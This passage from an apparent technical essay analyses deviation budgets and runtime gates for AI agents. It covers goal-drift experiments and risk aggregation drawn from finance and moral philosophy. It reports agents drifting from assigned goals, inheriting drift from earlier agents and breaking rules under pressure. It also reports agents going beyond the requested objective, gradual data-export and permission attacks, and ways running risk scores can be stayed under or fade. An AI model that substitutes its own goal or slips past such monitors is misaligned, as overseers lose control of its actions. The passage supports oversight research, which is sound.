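### From a distance to a charge

Skalse and colleagues prove that the distance limits the loss. If the new goal ranks one policy at least as high as another, then switching to it costs, under the original goal, at most

U × (best possible score − worst possible score) × distance

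The scores in brackets are under the original goal. U is a constant that is the same for every pair of goals, and U = 2 is large enough for every row in the table. For example, the limit for "move active customers, delete nobody" is 2 × 60 × 0.26, or about 31 points, and the worst loss is 30. There is also a proven lower limit of the same form, so a large distance means that the new goal could cause a large loss.

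The best argument for counting a change of goal against the budget is that overseers could do it before any harm happens. They could deduct points for the most harm the new goal might cause, using the same points as for other deviations. A slight change of goal would use little of the budget.

However, the theorem does not give the size of U, which is needed to convert the distance into points. Two goals at the same distance can also have different worst losses, as the last two rows show.

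Estimates in larger environments are less reliable still. In small random worlds, one STARC distance correlated at 0.86 with the loss from pursuing the wrong goal, and EPIC at 0.78. But in a simulation of a robot arm, the estimated distance between two equivalent goals was 0.90 instead of 0, on a scale where opposite goals are 2 apart. Skalse and colleagues note that the estimates still ranked the test goals correctly. A correct ranking is enough for choosing between goals, but a budget that used these estimates would charge the agent heavily for a change that made no difference.

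### Goals written in ordinary language

Both methods need the two goals as reward functions, but an approved plan rarely includes even one. A plan to "move every customer to the new server" does not specify whether missing ten customers is ten times as bad as missing one, or whether a complete migration on Tuesday is better than a nearly complete one on Monday. Gleave and colleagues point out that reward functions for most real tasks are difficult or impossible to write down, and that people may not be able to work out their own by introspection.

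Overseers could score a few outcomes by comparing gambles, as they would for a single budget. The agent's new goal is harder to score because nobody wrote it down. Many reward functions fit the same behavior, including some that would lead to a deletion only when the server is full.

### Experiments on goal drift

Experiments on "goal drift", a language model's gradual departure from its assigned goal, avoid this problem by measuring behavior in settings where each action clearly serves one of two goals.

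Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had agents manage a simulated investment fund. The instructions set one goal, such as minimizing the emissions of the companies in the portfolio, while emails and news articles pressed for another, such as profit. The score for drift through actions was

drift = share of budget invested according to the goal in a run without pressure − the same share under pressure

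If the share fell from 80% to 60%, the score was 0.2. Four models whose instructions only stated the goal scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling the models that the stated goal was their "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly.

Drift increased when the agents first had to pursue the other goal temporarily, and it grew with the length of that phase. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet then returned to the original goal almost perfectly. The agents also drifted more by failing to sell old investments than by buying the wrong new ones, and a gate that checks only actions would miss those omissions too.

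To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with a meaningless message of the same length, and most drift scores fell sharply. When they instead filled the phase with examples of the agent giving nonsense replies, drift rose with the number of examples. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behavior, although most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

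Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift*. Every model except the older GPT-4o mini stayed on the profit goal for 30 steps under pressure. But several drifted when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Only GPT-5.1 resisted drift consistently across the tests. A company that hands a half-finished migration from one agent to another may therefore pass on a changed goal.

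*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which agents wrote software under a rule that favored one value over another, while comments in the code contained arguments against the rule. When the rule favored speed and the comments favored security, GPT-5 mini broke the rule more and more often, and by the ninth of 12 requests it did so in every run. It mostly followed rules that favored security.

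None of these models is still current, and all three experiments forced a choice between two opposed goals. The scores also measure departure from instructions, not harm. The more secure code might have been better for the company, or it might have slowed down a payment system for no benefit. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) concludes that testing still lacks a criterion for goal drift and that the proposed measures are early and not standardized. Overseers are therefore far from being able to convert a drift score of 0.2 into points to subtract from a budget.

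### Approval whatever the size

The objection to assigning points to a change of goal would remain even if the distances were exact. The company gave the agent 100 points to use while moving every customer. An agent that uses 20 of them to abandon that goal is using the allowance for a task nobody approved. Its access rights are also tied to the approved task, so it may not use its permission to delete duplicates during a full migration to remove customers.

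On this view, the size of the expected loss is irrelevant. If the agent adopted a goal that turned out to serve the company better, the change would count as zero in the budget and pass through the gate without anyone being told, even though the company might have had reasons for the original goal that the agent didn't know. In their tests, Cao and colleagues similarly treat authorization as a hard constraint that can't be traded against completing the task. They count going beyond the requested objective as a separate violation, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 committed in about 13% of runs.

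Public contracts follow a similar rule. The European Union's *Directive 2014/24/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) lets a public body make small changes to a contract without inviting new bids if the total value of successive changes stays below both a fixed threshold and 10% of the original price, or 15% for construction. This limit is a deviation budget. But no change made under it may alter the "overall nature" of the contract, however little it costs.

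The directive also describes substantial changes, including any that would have let in other bidders, or led the public body to accept a different bid, if they had been in the original terms. Overseers could similarly ask whether they would have approved an agent's plan, with the same permissions and budget, if it had contained the new goal from the start.

### Instructions always need interpreting

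Supporters of pricing can reply that no plan settles every detail. Someone has to decide whether "every customer" includes test accounts, duplicates and people who have asked for their data to be erased. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains OpenAI's rules for its models, says agents are expected to fill in such details themselves while carefully controlling side effects.

Sending every interpretation back for approval would defeat the purpose of using an agent. If a migration involved 200 small decisions and each took an engineer two minutes to approve, the approvals would take almost seven hours. The engineer would probably stop reading the requests long before the end and might miss an important one.

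This is a good argument against requiring approval for every interpretation. It doesn't show that narrowing the goal to active customers is an interpretation, because "every customer" plainly includes the inactive ones.

### Charging clarifications and sending back substitutions

A reasonable compromise is to charge the budget when the agent clarifies the goal by picking one of the readings that the approved wording leaves open, and to require approval when the agent replaces the approved goal with another.

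The charge for a clarification can follow the same method as the price of a skipped step:

charge = chance that the reading is wrong × cost of correcting it

Suppose the agent leaves out 300 test accounts. If there is a 10% chance that the engineers wanted them, and moving them later would cost $60, the charge is $6, or 2 points. This works only while someone can still correct the agent's interpretation, so the agent should ask before deleting the test accounts.

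One way to detect a substitution is to use the list of point values. Overseers can add up the points for the planned deviations under the original goal and again under the agent's reading. Narrowing the goal to active customers lowers the total from 134 points to 40, so the new reading excuses most of what the agent did. Leaving out the test accounts would barely change the total. This test needs a threshold, though, so the size of the change matters again and a small substitution could still go undetected.

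Substitutions can also happen in small steps. An agent might go from "every customer" to "every customer with a valid address", then to "customers who have bought something in five years", and finally to "customers active in the last two years". Each step looks like a minor clarification. Overseers should therefore compare every reading with the approved wording, not with the previous reading. If they can measure the distance between readings, they can also add up the steps, because splitting a change never lowers the total, as with attainable utility.

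### When nobody can tell which it was

The compromise assumes that someone notices the new reading. According to *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), drift is hard to detect as it happens because it emerges gradually from actions that each look plausible. The agent may never state a new goal that a gate could check.

The same behavior can also have different causes. Menon and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini drifted when the instructions did not say that its existing investments counted as part of the budget, and followed the goal consistently when the instructions did. The researchers could not tell whether the model was really uncertain or whether its reading was biased toward what it already preferred. Drift from uncertainty would be a poor clarification, while drift from a biased reading would be closer to a substitution.

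Saebo and colleagues checked the code for violations and separately had another model look for deliberate ones. In some runs without any pressure, the code broke the rule but the second model found no sign of intent, which suggests that the agents had simply failed to follow it. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) also distinguishes agents that lose their goal altogether from agents that remember it but attach it to the wrong object, such as last year's customer table. These two faults need different repairs, and a single drift score doesn't show which one occurred.

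Overseers can protect the company without determining the cause if the original goal includes something they can count. Before anyone deletes records or wipes the old server, a program outside the agent can check that every customer on the old server is also on the new one. This check would catch missing customers whether the agent narrowed its goal, forgot it or made an ordinary mistake. A goal such as "tidy up the customer database" includes nothing to count, so a person would have to review the result before the agent does anything irreversible.

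## Do the charges add up?

The count of customers catches one kind of mistake before it becomes permanent. For most other mistakes, a single budget relies on a running total, which can be wrong even when the goal stays fixed and each charge is right on its own. The total limits the real harm only if deviations together never do more harm than the sum of their charges. If they do more, the agent can exceed the limit without anyone noticing, and if they do less, the gate stops work that the overseers would have allowed.

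### Two small deviations, one large loss

In the original migration, the deleted records had no copy. Suppose instead that last night's backup should contain them. An agent that skips the restore test but deletes nothing puts data at risk only if the server also fails, so the overseers charge 5 points. An agent that runs the test and then deletes the records can still restore them, so the overseers charge 5 points for that too. But if an agent skips the test and deletes the records, and the backup turns out to be broken, the records are gone. The overseers put the harm of the two deviations together at 60 points, but the running total is only 10. The gate allows both because its limit is 40.

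The gap arises because the chances multiply. The $180 price of the skipped test was based on a 2% chance that someone would need the backup within 30 days. Deleting records from the live server makes that need more likely. If the chance rises to 20%, the price of the skipped test rises to $1,800, although nothing about the test or the backup has changed. A fixed price for skipping the test can't be right for both agents that delete records and agents that don't.

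### Policies that judge the whole path

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) argue in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that the violations companies care about are often sequences of actions. An agent's job may include both reading a confidential database and emailing people outside the company, but an email sent after the database read may be a data breach. Ordinary access controls miss this because they check only whether the agent has permission for each action.

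Kaptein and colleagues propose policies that take four inputs: the agent's identity, its path so far, its proposed next action, and a record shared by all the company's agents. Each policy returns a score from 0 to 1, meant as the probability that the action violates it. Most policies need only a short summary of the path, so the gate doesn't have to reread all of it at every step. One of their example policies tracks the most sensitive data the agent has read. If that data ranks 4 on a scale of 5, any later email to an outsider scores 0.8, even a lunch invitation, because the policy ignores what the email contains.

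The shared record matters when different agents take the dangerous steps. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) describes one agent reading from a sensitive source and a later agent writing related values into another application. The information can end up where company policy forbids it even if neither agent is malicious.

The gate then combines the scores of all policies:

combined score = 1 − (1 − score 1) × (1 − score 2) × …

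Kaptein and colleagues warn that under this rule many low-scoring policies can together block an action that none of them would block alone. If 20 policies each return 0.05, the combined score is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64. They recommend logging a new policy's scores for a while before letting it block anything.

The formula treats the policies as independent. If the same fact triggers all 20, such as the agent having opened the customer table, the real chance of a violation may be close to 5%. In the one working system described, the scores also reflect how serious a concern is, and nobody has yet compared them with actual violation rates. So a combined score of 0.64 doesn't mean that 64% of such actions would be violations.

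The proposed risk budget for a whole company adds up the combined score at the last step of every task. This avoids counting the same risk again at each step, but it can miss a risk. Under the email policy, the score drops to zero as soon as the agent does something other than contacting outsiders. If an agent emails confidential data and then closes the support ticket, the email would add nothing to the company's total. Recording the highest score in each run would prevent this.

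### Running scores that forget

Chitan (2026), in *Session Risk Memory (SRM)*, tested a running score on agent sessions of six or seven steps. A gate gives each action a risk score from 0 to 1, and the first three actions set a normal level for the session. The running score then changes as follows:

new score = 0.75 × old score + 0.25 × (risk above the normal level)

The system flags the session once the running score reaches 0.20. An agent whose actions are all 0.3 above normal reaches that threshold on the fourth action, but an agent that stays 0.19 above normal can continue forever without being flagged. Corll (2026) points out in *Peak + Accumulation* that, in general, a weighted average can never exceed its highest single step, so twenty suspicious steps in a row can score the same as one.

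The score also fades. After five steps at the normal level, less than a quarter of it remains, although a record deleted five steps ago is still gone. *OpenClaw PRISM* (2026) similarly lets the entries in its risk score expire. As the score rises, the system first warns the model, then blocks high-risk tools, and finally stops the agent from starting other agents. Expiry is reasonable for signs of suspicion, which may turn out to mean nothing, but a budget for harm has to keep past charges.

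Chitan's test used 80 sessions, half of them attacks in which the agent gradually exported data, gained permissions or skipped required approvals. Both the gate alone and the version with the running score caught all 40 attacks. With the running score, the reported false alarm rate fell from 5% to zero, but the average detection came at step 4.45 instead of 4.05. The running score took about a quarter of a millisecond per step.

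These figures don't fit the rule Chitan describes, under which the system blocks a session if either the gate or the running score flags it. Adding a second reason to block cannot remove a false alarm or delay a detection, so the results probably come from the running score alone. The gate caught every attack by judging actions one at a time, so the test contained no combination of actions that only a running score could catch. Chitan also gave zero weight to the part of the score that compares an action's content with earlier actions. Reading confidential data and then sending an email would therefore raise the score only if one of the two actions looked risky by itself.

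### Counting the same harm twice

Some deviations do less harm together than their charges suggest. In the migration under its original goal, the overseers charged 50 points for deleting 12,000 records and 20 for leaving inactive customers behind. If the deleted records belonged to those customers, the 20 points may count part of the same loss again. Without those 20 points, the total falls from 134 to 114.

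When the charges are chances of failure, their total depends on how much the failures overlap. Suppose two deviations each have a 10% chance of spoiling the migration. If the chances are independent, the chance that at least one deviation spoils it is 10% + 10% − 1% = 19%, where subtracting 1% avoids counting twice the cases in which both do. If one hidden fault causes both failures, the chance is 10%, and if the failures never happen in the same run, it is 20%. The combined chance is never less than the largest single chance or more than the sum. *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) uses this range to trace a risky run to one severe step or several moderate ones.

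A plain sum therefore doesn't understate the chance that something goes wrong, provided each 10% already reflects what else the agent has done. But it doesn't measure how bad the result would be, because two failures that are each harmless alone can together cause the loss of the database.

### How banks and insurers combine unlike risks

Banks and insurers have to set aside money for loan defaults, market losses, fraud and natural disasters. They usually calculate a charge for each risk on its own, meaning the amount needed to survive a bad year. Adding these charges assumes that every risk has its bad year at the same time. Many firms instead use correlations, which measure how closely losses move together on a scale from −1 to 1:

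total = √(sum over all pairs of correlation × charge × charge)

The sum counts each pair in both orders and also pairs each charge with itself, at a correlation of 1. With charges of 30, 40 and 50 and correlations of 0.25, it is

30² + 40² + 50² + 2 × 0.25 × (30 × 40 + 30 × 50 + 40 × 50) = 7,350

The square root is about 86, compared with a plain sum of 120. The difference of 34 is the benefit of diversification. If the correlations were all 1, the formula would give 120, and if they were all zero it would give about 71.

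This discount applies to amounts set aside for bad outcomes. Expected losses add up exactly, whatever their correlation, so a budget measured in expected losses doesn't get the discount.

The formula also can't represent the backup example. Correlations cannot exceed 1, so two charges of 5 can never combine to more than 10. Skipping the test changes how large a loss the deletion can cause, which correlation doesn't capture because it only describes whether two given losses tend to happen together.

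Banks have met the same problem. Suppose a bank lends dollars to a company that earns pesos. It may calculate the currency risk assuming the company will always repay, and the default risk assuming the exchange rate will stay the same. If the peso falls sharply, the company can't repay, and neither calculation includes that loss. According to VoxEU, research for the Basel Committee, an international group of banking supervisors, calls this a "compounding effect". When the committee announced its *Working paper on the interaction of market and credit risk* (2009), it noted that the financial crisis had shown how the two risks may reinforce each other.

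### Dividing the total among its parts

When a total is smaller than the sum of its parts, we need a rule for how much of it to attribute to each part. An obvious rule is to charge each part the difference between the total with it and the total without it. *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios* (Tasche, 2007) shows that if combining risks never makes the total larger than the sum of the separate risks, these charges never add up to more than the total and usually add up to less.

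Euler allocation, named after the mathematician Leonhard Euler, avoids the shortfall. It asks how fast the total would grow if one part grew slightly, and multiplies that rate by the part's size. Under the correlation formula, the share of the 30-point risk is

30 × (30 + 0.25 × 40 + 0.25 × 50) / 85.73 = 18.37

| Charge alone | Total with the risk minus total without it | Euler share |
|---|---|---|
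| 30 | 14.32 | 18.37 |
| 40 | 21.31 | 27.99 |
| 50 | 30.05 | 39.37 |
| Sum: 120 | 65.68 | 85.73 |

The Euler shares add up because doubling every charge doubles the total. Tasche also shows that they are the only shares that reliably indicate which activities to expand. If an activity earns more per unit of its share than the company earns overall, expanding it by a small amount improves the company's return on risk.

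The method is awkward for a gate because it requires parts that can grow slightly, and an agent can't skip 1% more of a restore test. It also requires the full list of risks, but the gate has to decide about the first deviation before it's clear whether there will be a second. According to *Capital allocation under the Fundamental Review of Trading Book*, parts that offset each other can also receive negative shares. For an agent, a negative share would mean earning back budget by taking another action, which Chen's toll does not allow.

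Chen accepts that there are other legitimate ways to divide a total, including one based on the Shapley value, which averages what each part adds over every possible order. In the backup example, whichever deviation comes first adds 5 points and whichever comes second adds 55, so each averages 30. This is a fair way to divide responsibility after the task, but it too requires knowing everything the agent did.

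### When value at risk penalizes diversification

The result also depends on how the company measures a bad outcome. A common measure is value at risk, the smallest amount that losses exceed with no more than a set probability, such as 5%. If an action has a 4% chance of losing 100 and otherwise loses nothing, its value at risk is zero because 4% is below the cutoff. Two such independent actions have a 7.84% chance of at least one loss, so their combined value at risk is 100, even though their separate values add up to zero.

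If an agent instead takes one action with a 4% chance of losing 200, the value at risk is zero again. The average loss is 8 in both cases, but the single action has the lower value at risk, so a budget based on this measure would encourage an agent to concentrate its risks. It would also charge nothing for any number of unlikely losses if each loss were assessed separately.

Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, corrects this. It is 80 for each small action, about 103 for the pair and 160 for the single large action. Tasche notes that the expected shortfall of combined risks is never more than the sum of their separate expected shortfalls. But a gate would need a version designed for sequences, because of the inconsistency over time that Chen noted.

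### When correlations rise

Diversification helps least in a crisis, when a company needs it most, because losses that seem unrelated in ordinary years can then share a cause. In the example above, raising the correlations from 0.25 to 0.75 increases the total from 86 to about 110. With a limit of 100, the company would exceed it at any correlation above about 0.53.

The Joint Forum's *Developments in Modelling Risk Aggregation* (2010) reports on interviews with banks and insurers after the financial crisis. The Joint Forum was a group of international supervisors for banking, securities and insurance. Some firms calculated that diversification reduced their risk by as much as 60%. Others did not calculate a reduction for the whole company because they did not expect the reduction to last through a crisis. Many had come to consider correlation a poor guide to whether extreme losses coincide.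 Few users of risk aggregation models believed that an event with a calculated chance of 1 in 1,000 per year was really that rare.

An agent's deviations may be especially prone to sharing a cause. If the agent mistakes the live database for a test copy, it has a reason to skip the restore test, delete the records and leave customers behind, all in the same run. The mistake is a shared cause, like the bad batch of bearings in the nuclear pumps. Correlations estimated from successful runs would miss this, and a company with few failed runs has to rely mostly on successful ones. Until it has better data, the discount for diversification is hard to justify.

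### Three remedies and what they cost

The most accurate remedy is to charge each action for how much it changes the total risk, given everything the agent has already done. After a skipped test, the deletion is charged 55 points instead of 5. Chen defines the toll this way. The charges still add up to the total risk at the end, as in the no-splitting result, provided the risk doesn't depend on the order of the actions.

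This takes a lot of computation. A task with 200 priced actions needs 400 risk estimates, one for each action and one for its safe default. If each estimate takes 1,000 simulated runs, the gate has to simulate 400,000 runs. Chen would therefore keep simulation and human review for high-stakes actions and use quick upper estimates for the rest. *DreamGuard* (2026) instead uses a trained model that keeps a compressed record of the run, uses it to score the next action, and then allows, holds or blocks that action. But such a model may misjudge combinations that were not in its training data.

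Order also causes a problem when one of the deviations is an omission. If the agent deletes the records first, skipping the test later adds 55 points, but the gate has no action to stop. The gate would have to treat the test as skipped until the agent has passed it, and calculate the charge for the deletion on that assumption.

A simpler remedy is a list of surcharges for dangerous pairs. The overseers keep the two charges of 5 and add 50 when both deviations occur. The gate only has to look up the pair, and it refuses little harmless work. The burden falls on the people who write the list, since 20 kinds of deviation form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Surcharges for pairs aren't always enough. If a company has three copies of its data, deleting any two may be tolerable, but deleting all three is a disaster.

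The overseers could also charge every deviation for the most harm it could add in any combination. The skipped test and the deletion would then be charged 55 points each, which covers their joint harm of 60 in either order. This requires almost no computation during the task, but with a limit of 40 the gate would block either deviation on its own.

| Method | Test skipped | Records deleted | Both | What the gate allows with a limit of 40 |
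|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 5 | 5 | 10 | both |
| Change in total risk | 5 | 5 | 60 | either one |
| Surcharge for the pair | 5 | 5 | 60 | either one, if the pair is on the list |
| Upper bound | 55 | 55 | 110 | neither |

Caution is also hard to measure. The Joint Forum points out that complex models have many places to add a safety margin, so the margins can add up, or adjustments in different places can cancel out. Sometimes it isn't obvious which direction of adjustment is cautious.

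Opoku and Banahene use complete past runs to set the level of caution. They combine the scores of all the steps in a run with the same formula as Kaptein and colleagues, but they don't rely on the result as a probability. Instead, they choose the highest cutoff at which few of the past runs would have been accepted and then failed. With 99 past runs and a target of 8%, the cutoff may let through at most seven failures, because the method adds one to the failure count for safety and divides by 100. Steps within a run may depend on each other in any way, but future runs must resemble past ones.

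In their tests, mostly simulations of agents that look up information and answer questions, the amount of refused work varied widely. In one stress test, a method that checked only the final answer let through failures in 11.1% of runs and intervened in 77%. Scoring the whole run cut failures to 0.4% but intervened in 87% of runs, and a version that also adjusted for changing conditions intervened in 90%. In a question-answering test, however, scoring the whole run lowered both the failure rate, from 12.2% to 1.0%, and the intervention rate, from 59% to 55%. The failure rate counts every refused run as safe, so a method can improve it just by refusing more. Whole-run scoring also treats all failures as equally bad unless someone weights them, so a harm of 10 counts the same as a harm of 60.

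### Separate budgets miss interactions too

Separate limits do not solve the problem. If the limit is 25 points for skipped steps and 40 for deletions, the skipped test and the deletion use 5 points each, and neither comes close to triggering an alarm. The Joint Forum found the same weakness in firms that sort their risks into compartments. Exposures in different compartments often share a cause, which managers may miss if they look at one compartment at a time.

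With separate budgets, there is no grand total in which the same harm could be counted twice. But a single loss may still cause an agent to reach two limits, such as one on deleted records and another on customers left behind.

For a dangerous pair that the overseers already know about, an ordering rule works better than any charge. Kaptein and colleagues describe a policy that blocks access to personal data until a required check appears in the agent's path. An equivalent rule for the migration would block deletions until the agent has passed a restore test. An agent that follows the approved plan loses no work under this rule, and the overseers don't have to decide whether the joint harm is 60 points or 600.

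## Small chances of irreversible harm

A passed restore test makes permanent loss unlikely, but the backup drive could still fail an hour later. Even listing the tables in a database has a tiny chance of triggering a fault that destroys it. Under strict priority, an agent has to compare such chances before it considers anything else. Suppose one way of running the migration takes a year and has a 10-in-a-billion chance of permanent loss, while another takes a day and has an 11-in-a-billion chance. The agent must choose the one that takes a year. Allowing some slack would let it treat the two chances as equal, but small allowances at every step can add up to a large total.

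### The dilemma of Jackson and Smith

Philosophers know this as a problem for moral absolutism, the view that some kinds of act are wrong whatever the consequences. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) asked what absolutists should do when they are unsure whether an act is of the forbidden kind. In its example, two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save either group is to shoot the skier responsible. The absolutist may kill a deliberate attacker but never an innocent person, and can't tell whether the skiers know what they are doing.

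An absolutist needs a threshold for how likely an act must be to be of the forbidden kind before it is ruled out, since forbidding acts with any chance of it would rule out almost everything and requiring certainty would rule out almost nothing. The rule might forbid any act with more than a 10% chance of killing an innocent person. If each of two skiers has an independent 9% chance of being innocent, the absolutist may shoot either one. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.91², or about 17%, so shooting both is forbidden.

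Limiting the risk of each action still lets the total risk grow over a long task. If the limit is a 1% chance of disaster per action, an agent may take 100 independent actions at 0.9% each, which together have about a 60% chance of causing at least one disaster. A lower limit only delays the problem. At 0.01% per action, the total reaches 60% after about 9,200 actions.

### Huemer's objection

*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer 2010) extends the dilemma to every view on which one consideration outweighs any amount of another. The threshold conflicts with a principle Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong", on which if doing A is acceptable whether or not you do B, and doing B is acceptable whether or not you do A, then doing both is acceptable.

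The words "whether or not" exclude cases where one action changes what another does. For example, a bomb technician might be able to defuse a bomb by cutting either of two wires, but set it off by cutting both. The skipped restore test and the deletion are excluded for the same reason. The principle does cover 100 unrelated deletions, each with its own backup.

The threshold could instead apply to the whole sequence, so that earlier risks count against later ones, but Huemer objects that this would abolish criminal courts. Suppose the limit on the risk of punishing an innocent person is 1%, and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is 0.001%. Over a million convictions, they would punish about ten innocent people on average, and the chance of punishing at least one would be over 99.99%.

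It is also unclear whose risks to count. If all juries share one total, the standard of proof has to rise with every conviction. If each jury counts only its own risks, a defendant's verdict depends on which other trials the jurors have sat on.

Huemer would give up strict priority. If a harm that is certain to happen gives a reason of weight W against an action, a chance p of that harm gives a reason of weight p × W, which enough good can outweigh. A single budget based on expected loss treats risk the same way.

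### Counting risks person by person

In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) reply that thresholds avoid the dilemma if the rule rests on what each individual can object to. Each skier can object only to his own 9% chance of being shot while innocent, and nobody bears the combined 17%, so the absolutist may shoot both.

But risks can also accumulate on one person. *Morality Under Risk* (Lee-Stronach, 2018) describes a patient who needs three treatments. Each treatment's chance of harm is below the threshold, but the combined chance is above it. The patient can object to the total, so the conflict returns.

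Huemer argues against a similar view by imagining a soldier who can end a war in several ways. One is to shoot a man who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent. Another is to destroy one of ten cities, chosen at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants. If nobody may face more than a 10% risk of being killed while innocent, the soldier must not shoot the man but may destroy the city.

For AI agents, the reply works, if at all, only when the possible harms fall on different people, such as 100 customers who each face a 0.9% chance of losing their own data. A company that would suffer from any of the 100 losses can object to the 60% chance of at least one loss. Overseers could still limit the risk to each person, as the rocket rules do, but they also need a limit on the total risk.

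### Judging each choice on its own

Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, instead does not add up a total across choices. Thresholds apply only to single choices, and a series of permitted choices is itself permitted. Shooting both skiers with one bullet counts as two choices if the shooter could also have shot each of them separately. If the only available shot hits both, it is one choice and is forbidden. Tarsney admits that this result is extremely counterintuitive. For an agent, deleting 100 tables with one command would be acceptable only if the agent could also have deleted them one at a time.

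Tarsney accepts this because the alternatives look worse. Suppose a person may take a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. Then a thousand people may each take that risk in separate cases, even though at least one innocent person will almost certainly die. Forbidding one person from taking the same risk a thousand times would imply that each person has a lifetime "moral risk budget" that can run out, which Tarsney finds implausible.

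This is a reasonable complaint about a theory of personal duty, but overseers are deciding how much risk to accept from a system they run. If they judged every action separately, they would permit the 60% chance of disaster they want to prevent.

Tarsney also offers a rare argument for a particular threshold. Suppose I may have promised to help a friend paint a house today, but I would rather watch a game. Assume that keeping a promise is better than any amount of enjoyment, and breaking one is worse than any loss of it. If the chance that I promised is at least 50%, painting is at least as likely as watching the game to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some levels. I then have no good reason to watch the game.

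The argument gives a threshold of 50%, or somewhat less if I might not enjoy the game. Tarsney concedes that this seems far too lax for grave harms and leaves room for stricter principles. An overseer would hardly accept a 49% chance of losing a database, so the limit for an agent needs a different justification.

### Capping the value of the work

Lazar and Lee-Stronach argue in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019) that absolutists can answer their critics with ordinary expected utility. Martin Smith illustrates the approach in *How to Model Lexical Priority* (2025) with the claim that no number of mild headaches is as bad as a death. Suppose one headache scores −1, two score −1.5, three score −1.75, and so on. The total never reaches −2, so a death that scores −2 is worse than any number of headaches, even though every score is finite.

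We can try the same method on the migration, with invented numbers. Suppose the work can never be worth more than 1,000 points, and losing the database subtracts 100,000. No amount of work can justify a chance of losing the database above 1%, because 1% of 100,000 is 1,000. A single action with a 0.9% chance of losing it has an expected loss of 900 points, so it is acceptable if it adds more than 900 points of value. Two such actions have an expected loss of about 1,792 points, which is more than all the work could be worth.

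The agent may therefore take either action but not both. This doesn't violate Huemer's principle, because once the agent has taken one action, too little value remains to justify the other.

Martin Smith objects that the method values people's wellbeing unequally, since the millionth person's headache counts for almost nothing. This objection is serious for a moral theory, but less so for a database migration, whose value is limited. Overseers would also have to decide whether the cap applies to each action or to the whole task, and Lee-Stronach acknowledges that the reply depends on a principled answer.

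This reply handles long tasks better than the others because it gives the loss of the database a finite weight. It therefore supports priority only when the loss is certain or fairly likely, and works like a single budget when the chance is smaller.

### Ignoring the smallest risks

Another reply keeps the ordered lists of values from Hausner's theorem but leaves out negligible risks. Lee-Stronach (2017) defends lexical priority this way in *Moral priorities under risk*. In Martin Smith's example, driving to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend has a 1-in-10-million chance of killing someone. A strict ranking of lives over headaches forbids the drive, however many headaches it would relieve. The drive is allowed if people may ignore any risk below 1 in 5 million.

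Anyone can make a risk look smaller by dividing it into separate outcomes. Suppose a pile of 10 million pills contains ten poisoned ones. The chance of picking a poisoned pill at random is 1 in a million, which is too high to ignore. But if each poisoned pill counts as a separate outcome, each has a chance of 1 in 10 million and falls below the threshold. An agent could similarly divide "some of the 12,000 records are lost" into 12,000 outcomes, one for each record, and ignore them all.

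Lee-Stronach proposes comparing the probability of each outcome with that of the most likely one, so that at least one outcome always remains. But Martin Smith proves that dividing the outcomes more finely can still change the verdict.

Martin Smith proposes ignoring an outcome only if it would be abnormal, meaning it would need a special explanation. A visitor who spends an hour unprotected in a quarantine ward has a tiny chance of catching the disease in any particular second. But an infection in that second would need no special explanation, so the visitor can't ignore it, however finely the hour is divided.

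In the migration, this test favors precautions. If an agent compresses records with an untested tool and loses them, the loss needs no special explanation. A permanent loss would need one, such as two drives failing on the same night, if the agent had first made two copies and restored both successfully. But the test can be too strict about random events. One poisoned pill in a billion would still count as a risk, because picking it would need no more explanation than picking any other. Abnormality also can't be added up like probability, so Martin Smith still uses probabilities for the remaining risks.

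### A budget for the chance of disaster

For long tasks, overseers could set a separate limit on the total chance of irreversible harm. The gate would work like Chen's, but instead of a toll it would subtract the estimated chance that each action causes such harm, given everything the agent has done so far. If the limit is 1% and each action uses 0.01%, the agent can take 100 actions, and the total chance of irreversible harm is at most 1%, provided the estimates are not too low.

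Such small chances are hard to estimate. To be 95% confident that a type of action causes permanent loss less than once in 10,000 times, a company would need about 30,000 past cases without a loss. Most companies will have fewer comparable cases than that, so they would have to group actions into broad classes and round the chances up.

The same dilemma arises when the limit applies to each task separately. A company that runs 1,000 tasks a year, each with a limit of 1%, could have about ten disasters a year without any task exceeding its limit. To keep the yearly chance of a disaster to 1%, it would have to limit each task to 0.001% on average. With a shared yearly budget, a gate might allow a deletion in January and refuse an identical one in December, much as Huemer's juries would treat similar defendants differently. Such differences are unfair to defendants, who can demand equal treatment,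 but they are an ordinary result of a company having a budget.

A harder problem arises when every remaining option exceeds the risk limit. Lee-Stronach raises it against Patrick Hawley's rule, which removes every option above the limit and then chooses among the rest. Suppose a doctor has to treat 30 patients, each of whom is 90% likely to respond to drug A and 10% likely to respond to drug B. The wrong drug harms the patient. The chance that drug A suits all 30 is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so giving it to everyone has about a 96% chance of harming somebody. With a limit of 95%, the rule forbids this, although it is clearly the best available treatment.

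Lee-Stronach also proves a more general result. If a rule always gives an answer and forbids some risky action whatever the alternatives are, then in some situations it will forbid an action that turns out at least as well as every alternative in all circumstances, and better in some. For example, it might forbid a dangerous drug when the only other drug is certain to kill the patient.

Unlike the doctor, an agent can usually stop and ask. But stopping halfway through a migration may endanger data, for instance if the old server is failing. The gate should therefore count only the risk an action adds compared with stopping against the budget, and send the decision to a person if acting and stopping are both dangerous.

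### Is this still priority?

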